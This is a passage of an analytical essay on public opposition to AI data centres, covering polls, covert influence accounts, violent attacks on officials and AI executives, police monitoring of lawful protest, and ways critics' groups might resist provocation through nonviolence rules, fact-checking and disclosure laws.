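Gallup's March 2026 poll, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found that 71% of Americans would oppose an AI data centre where they live, including 48% who would oppose it strongly. Only 53% would oppose a nuclear power plant. Opponents of data centres mostly mentioned water, energy, pollution and the effect on their neighbourhoods. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans were opposed.

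Other polls found different levels of opposition. In one from Harvard and MIT, 32% opposed a local data centre and 40% supported it, so the wording of the question probably matters a lot. Opinion also seems to have shifted quickly. Masley cites two polls by the news site Heatmap, in which voters were evenly split in August 2025 and 71% were opposed by the following May.

Hardly anyone saw the Chinese accounts' posts, so the posts can't explain a swing like that, even though it makes people wonder whether somebody engineered it. Jim Prosser, a communications consultant quoted in Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), pointed out that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of New York had both turned against data centres. He thought a Chinese plot was unlikely to have achieved that.

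The reports can still do damage if readers remember only that China was involved. Roth, an editor at the media-criticism group Project Censored, worries that critics with valid concerns will keep quiet to avoid being called foreign agents. He also notes that Alethea's research covers only data centres and is not evidence about criticism of AI in general. DiResta compares the episode to the years after 2016, when some people on the left dismissed genuine opponents as "Russian bots".

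This is an attractive substitute for provocation because somebody else's fake accounts have already supplied the embarrassing material, so the provoker doesn't need an angry reaction from the critics.

### Real attacks and a broad label

Some opponents of AI are dangerous. On 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. Associated Press' *Indianapolis councilman says shots fired at home* (2026) reports that the attacker left a note reading "No Data Centers". Prosecutors have charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder over the attack on Sam Altman's home four days later. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials elsewhere. Given these attacks and threats, police would be failing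 at their job if they ignored public threats.

Police watching for violence against data centres have also flagged lawful speech and protest. In December 2025 a police intelligence centre in Philadelphia warned other agencies that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking data centres. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained the bulletin and reported on it in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. The centre admitted it had no specific information about plans to attack data centres in the area. Its examples included an unnamed internet user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme, and references to a fictional war on machines in the novel *Dune*. It also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning constitutionally protected speech and protest, as an indicator of risk.

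Federal agencies and other intelligence centres have circulated unpublished reports about "anti-tech extremism", according to Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* objects that the label treats worries about water, jobs and surveillance as a single threat. That objection seems right. Someone worried about the water supply and someone planning a shooting may both oppose a data centre, so police can learn almost nothing about who will be violent from that opposition alone.

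A broad label also helps provokers because it prepares an audience to blame a whole movement for one person's act. The post about burning down data centres would have served just as well as an example if an impersonation account had written it. A narrower standard, limited to threats, named targets and signs of preparation, would give provokers less to exploit. But it would miss some attackers who give no warning, and few officials would want to defend it after a murder.

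The same question arises over how much companies should know about their critics. Krištopaitytė (2026) reports on one company's plans in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. Boguslaw (2026) describes a push to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals, in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*. The designation would let AI companies and federal police exchange more information about citizens, and Boguslaw's sources expect them to use it mainly to watch critics. But one group that asked for the designation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, also campaigns for AI regulation. It argues that AI needs similar protection because so many essential services now rely on it.

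### Agreeing on rules before the protest

The best-supported way for critics to guard against provocation is to stay peaceful. The experiments on disruptive protest, Wasow's work on the 1960s and the history of nonviolent campaigns all suggest that critics lose less support when they do. There is less evidence that training or written rules keep critics peaceful, though civil rights organisers believed they did.

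Small improvements in self-control could make trouble much less likely. If an agreed code of conduct and a few calm stewards cut each person's chance of doing something ugly from 2% to 0.5%, the chance that at least one of the sixty people at the data centre's gate does so would fall from about 70% to 26%. With six hundred people, it would rise to about 95% even with these measures, so a provoker could wait for a bigger crowd.

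PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, requires its volunteers to sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Stop AI, a separate group, also had an explicit policy of nonviolence from the start. Even so, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 over an alleged threat from a person associated with Stop AI. Such rules can't control everyone who takes part, and they don't stop a fake account from claiming to belong to the group.

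A group that rules out every disruptive tactic gives up some attention and may lose members who think politeness has failed. Strict rules would probably push some of those people into a separate radical flank, which could help or hurt the wider movement.

### Disowning violence without hunting for infiltrators

Critics' organisations quickly condemned the attack on Altman's home. Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), published the same day, called it "utterly indefensible". PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) also condemned it and said that the suspect had joined the group's public Discord server, an online chat forum, about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly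 called for violence but that one had been "ambiguous".

Admitting to the ambiguous message was probably wise, since a reporter would have found it anyway. Still, five days after the attack, Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that both groups were facing questions, even though both had condemned the violence and said the suspect had never been a member. Nobody can say how much worse the coverage would have been if they had stayed silent.

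PauseAI did not suggest that the suspect was a plant. A group that wrongly blames an infiltrator has slandered someone and looks as if it was dodging responsibility. Even if it is right, it usually can't prove it at the time. Any group in PauseAI's position will still be tempted to blame one, particularly now that journalists have linked the John Doomer account to the industry's political network. It can instead say that whoever did this broke its rules, which is true whether or not they were a plant, and let people with access to evidence determine whether anyone sent them.

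A provoker could respond by producing incidents faster than volunteers can disown them. Each denial also repeats the group's name next to the violence, and the group's opponents can demand another denial for every unpleasant post by a stranger. A group might therefore do better to disown only serious violence or people with a real connection to the group.

### Checking before sharing, and warning people in advance

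A provocation spreads further when angry critics pass it on. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) tested a light remedy. They privately messaged more than 5,000 Twitter users who had shared links to unreliable news sites, asking each to judge whether one headline was accurate. Afterwards, the news these users shared came from slightly better sources on average.

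But a provoker who knows that critics check for lies can goad them with something true, like the spokesman's actual remark about people who moved there for the view. The Chinese accounts posted their comic strips next to links to legitimate news stories about electricity prices, and anyone who checked those stories would have found nothing wrong. It would help more to ask who made an item and whether it would still be worth sharing if it came from an opponent. Asking takes time, though, and a group that waits a day to react to everything will be late to some real scandals.

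Another approach is to teach people about manipulation before they meet it. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested short videos explaining common techniques, including scapegoating and attacks on a person instead of their argument. Two of the videos ran as advertisements on YouTube in a trial involving more than 22,000 people, and viewers were about 5 percentage points better than other users at recognising a technique within the next day. That gain is small, but it is cheap to produce.

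The main doubt is that such training may make people more suspicious without making them more discerning. Suppose people call 60% of manipulative posts and 20% of honest ones manipulative before training, and 70% and 30% after it. They now catch more manipulation but also distrust more honest posts, and they are no better at telling the two apart. *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed trials of games meant to teach the same skill and found roughly this pattern. The YouTube trial used videos and a different test, so the criticism may not fully apply to it.

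A general rise in suspicion would be a serious side effect for a movement that already worries about infiltrators. None of these trials tested whether a warning helps people keep their temper when insulted, or makes bystanders slower to blame someone who loses theirs. A provoker could also imitate the warnings. O'Leary's side was giving the people of Utah the same advice, not to fall for manipulation.

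### Making sponsors identify themselves

A big advantage of disclosure rules over suspicion is that they apply to everyone, from Build American AI to Anthropic, and don't require anyone to guess at motives.

Labels only help people who notice them, though. Wojdynski and Evans (2016), in *Going Native*, showed readers a news page with a labelled article that an advertiser had paid for. Fewer than one in ten recognised it as advertising. Clearer wording and better placement of the label improved this, so the details of a labelling rule matter a great deal. Most of the influencers in the Urban Legend campaigns didn't label their posts at all. American election law has mainly required labels on advertisements that a campaign pays to place, leaving a large gap for people paid to post opinions on their own accounts.

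Closing that gap would make a hidden payment an offence as well as an embarrassment, so operators would have more to lose if they were exposed. It would not stop an operator willing to break the rules. Operators could also respond by paying through several intermediaries, or by giving unpaid supporters an app that writes their posts.

Disclosure can also hurt honest critics. A large company has lawyers to fill in the forms, while a residents' association has a treasurer who does it in their spare time. The association's donors may not want their names published in a town where the company is the biggest employer. Foreign-agent laws are also risky because officials can choose whom to investigate, and these laws wouldn't cover a case like John Doomer, in which everyone involved may well be American. A spending threshold high enough to exempt residents' associations would solve part of the problem,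 but it would let small paid campaigns through.

### Insiders and independent investigators

The intent behind a provocation usually comes to light because an insider talks, as the former undercover officer Peter Francis did in 2013, or because somebody obtains the files. Whistleblower laws make talking less risky, but they mostly cover reports of crimes or serious dangers, and much provocation is legal. An employee who revealed why a public hearing was moved to a weekday morning might have no protection.

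Wider protection would mean more mistaken or malicious reports, and companies are entitled to keep some secrets. A provoker would probably respond by telling fewer people, which AI makes easier. A duty to keep the system's logs would partly make up for the missing witnesses, but only if someone outside the company could demand to see them.

Outside researchers once had a fairly easy way to check online campaigns independently. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, published more than 70 analyses of influence operations between 2019 and 2024. In October 2022, for example, Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six networks that it had linked to China and Iran. The researchers found that 84% of the 705,864 tweets had no likes. They could also check Twitter's conclusions about who was responsible against activity on other sites, and they sometimes disagreed with a platform's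 conclusions.

X published no comparable data with its announcement in August 2026, so outsiders couldn't easily check how many people the 200 accounts had reached. DiResta says political pressure had closed the Observatory by then, after opponents portrayed this kind of work as censorship. Sharing data also puts some users' privacy at risk, and operators can learn from published analyses which mistakes to avoid.

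Official inquiries can go much further because they can compel witnesses and demand documents, but they are slow. Britain's inquiry into undercover policing has taken more than a decade, and police destroyed some of the files before it could see them. People can also use an inquiry as a weapon by designing it to examine only one side. The six House members who wrote to the Justice Department named only opponents of AI infrastructure, but they also asked about foreign influence on chip exports. A fair investigation of that subject would have to include the Israeli-run fake accounts that defended Nvidia's chief executive.
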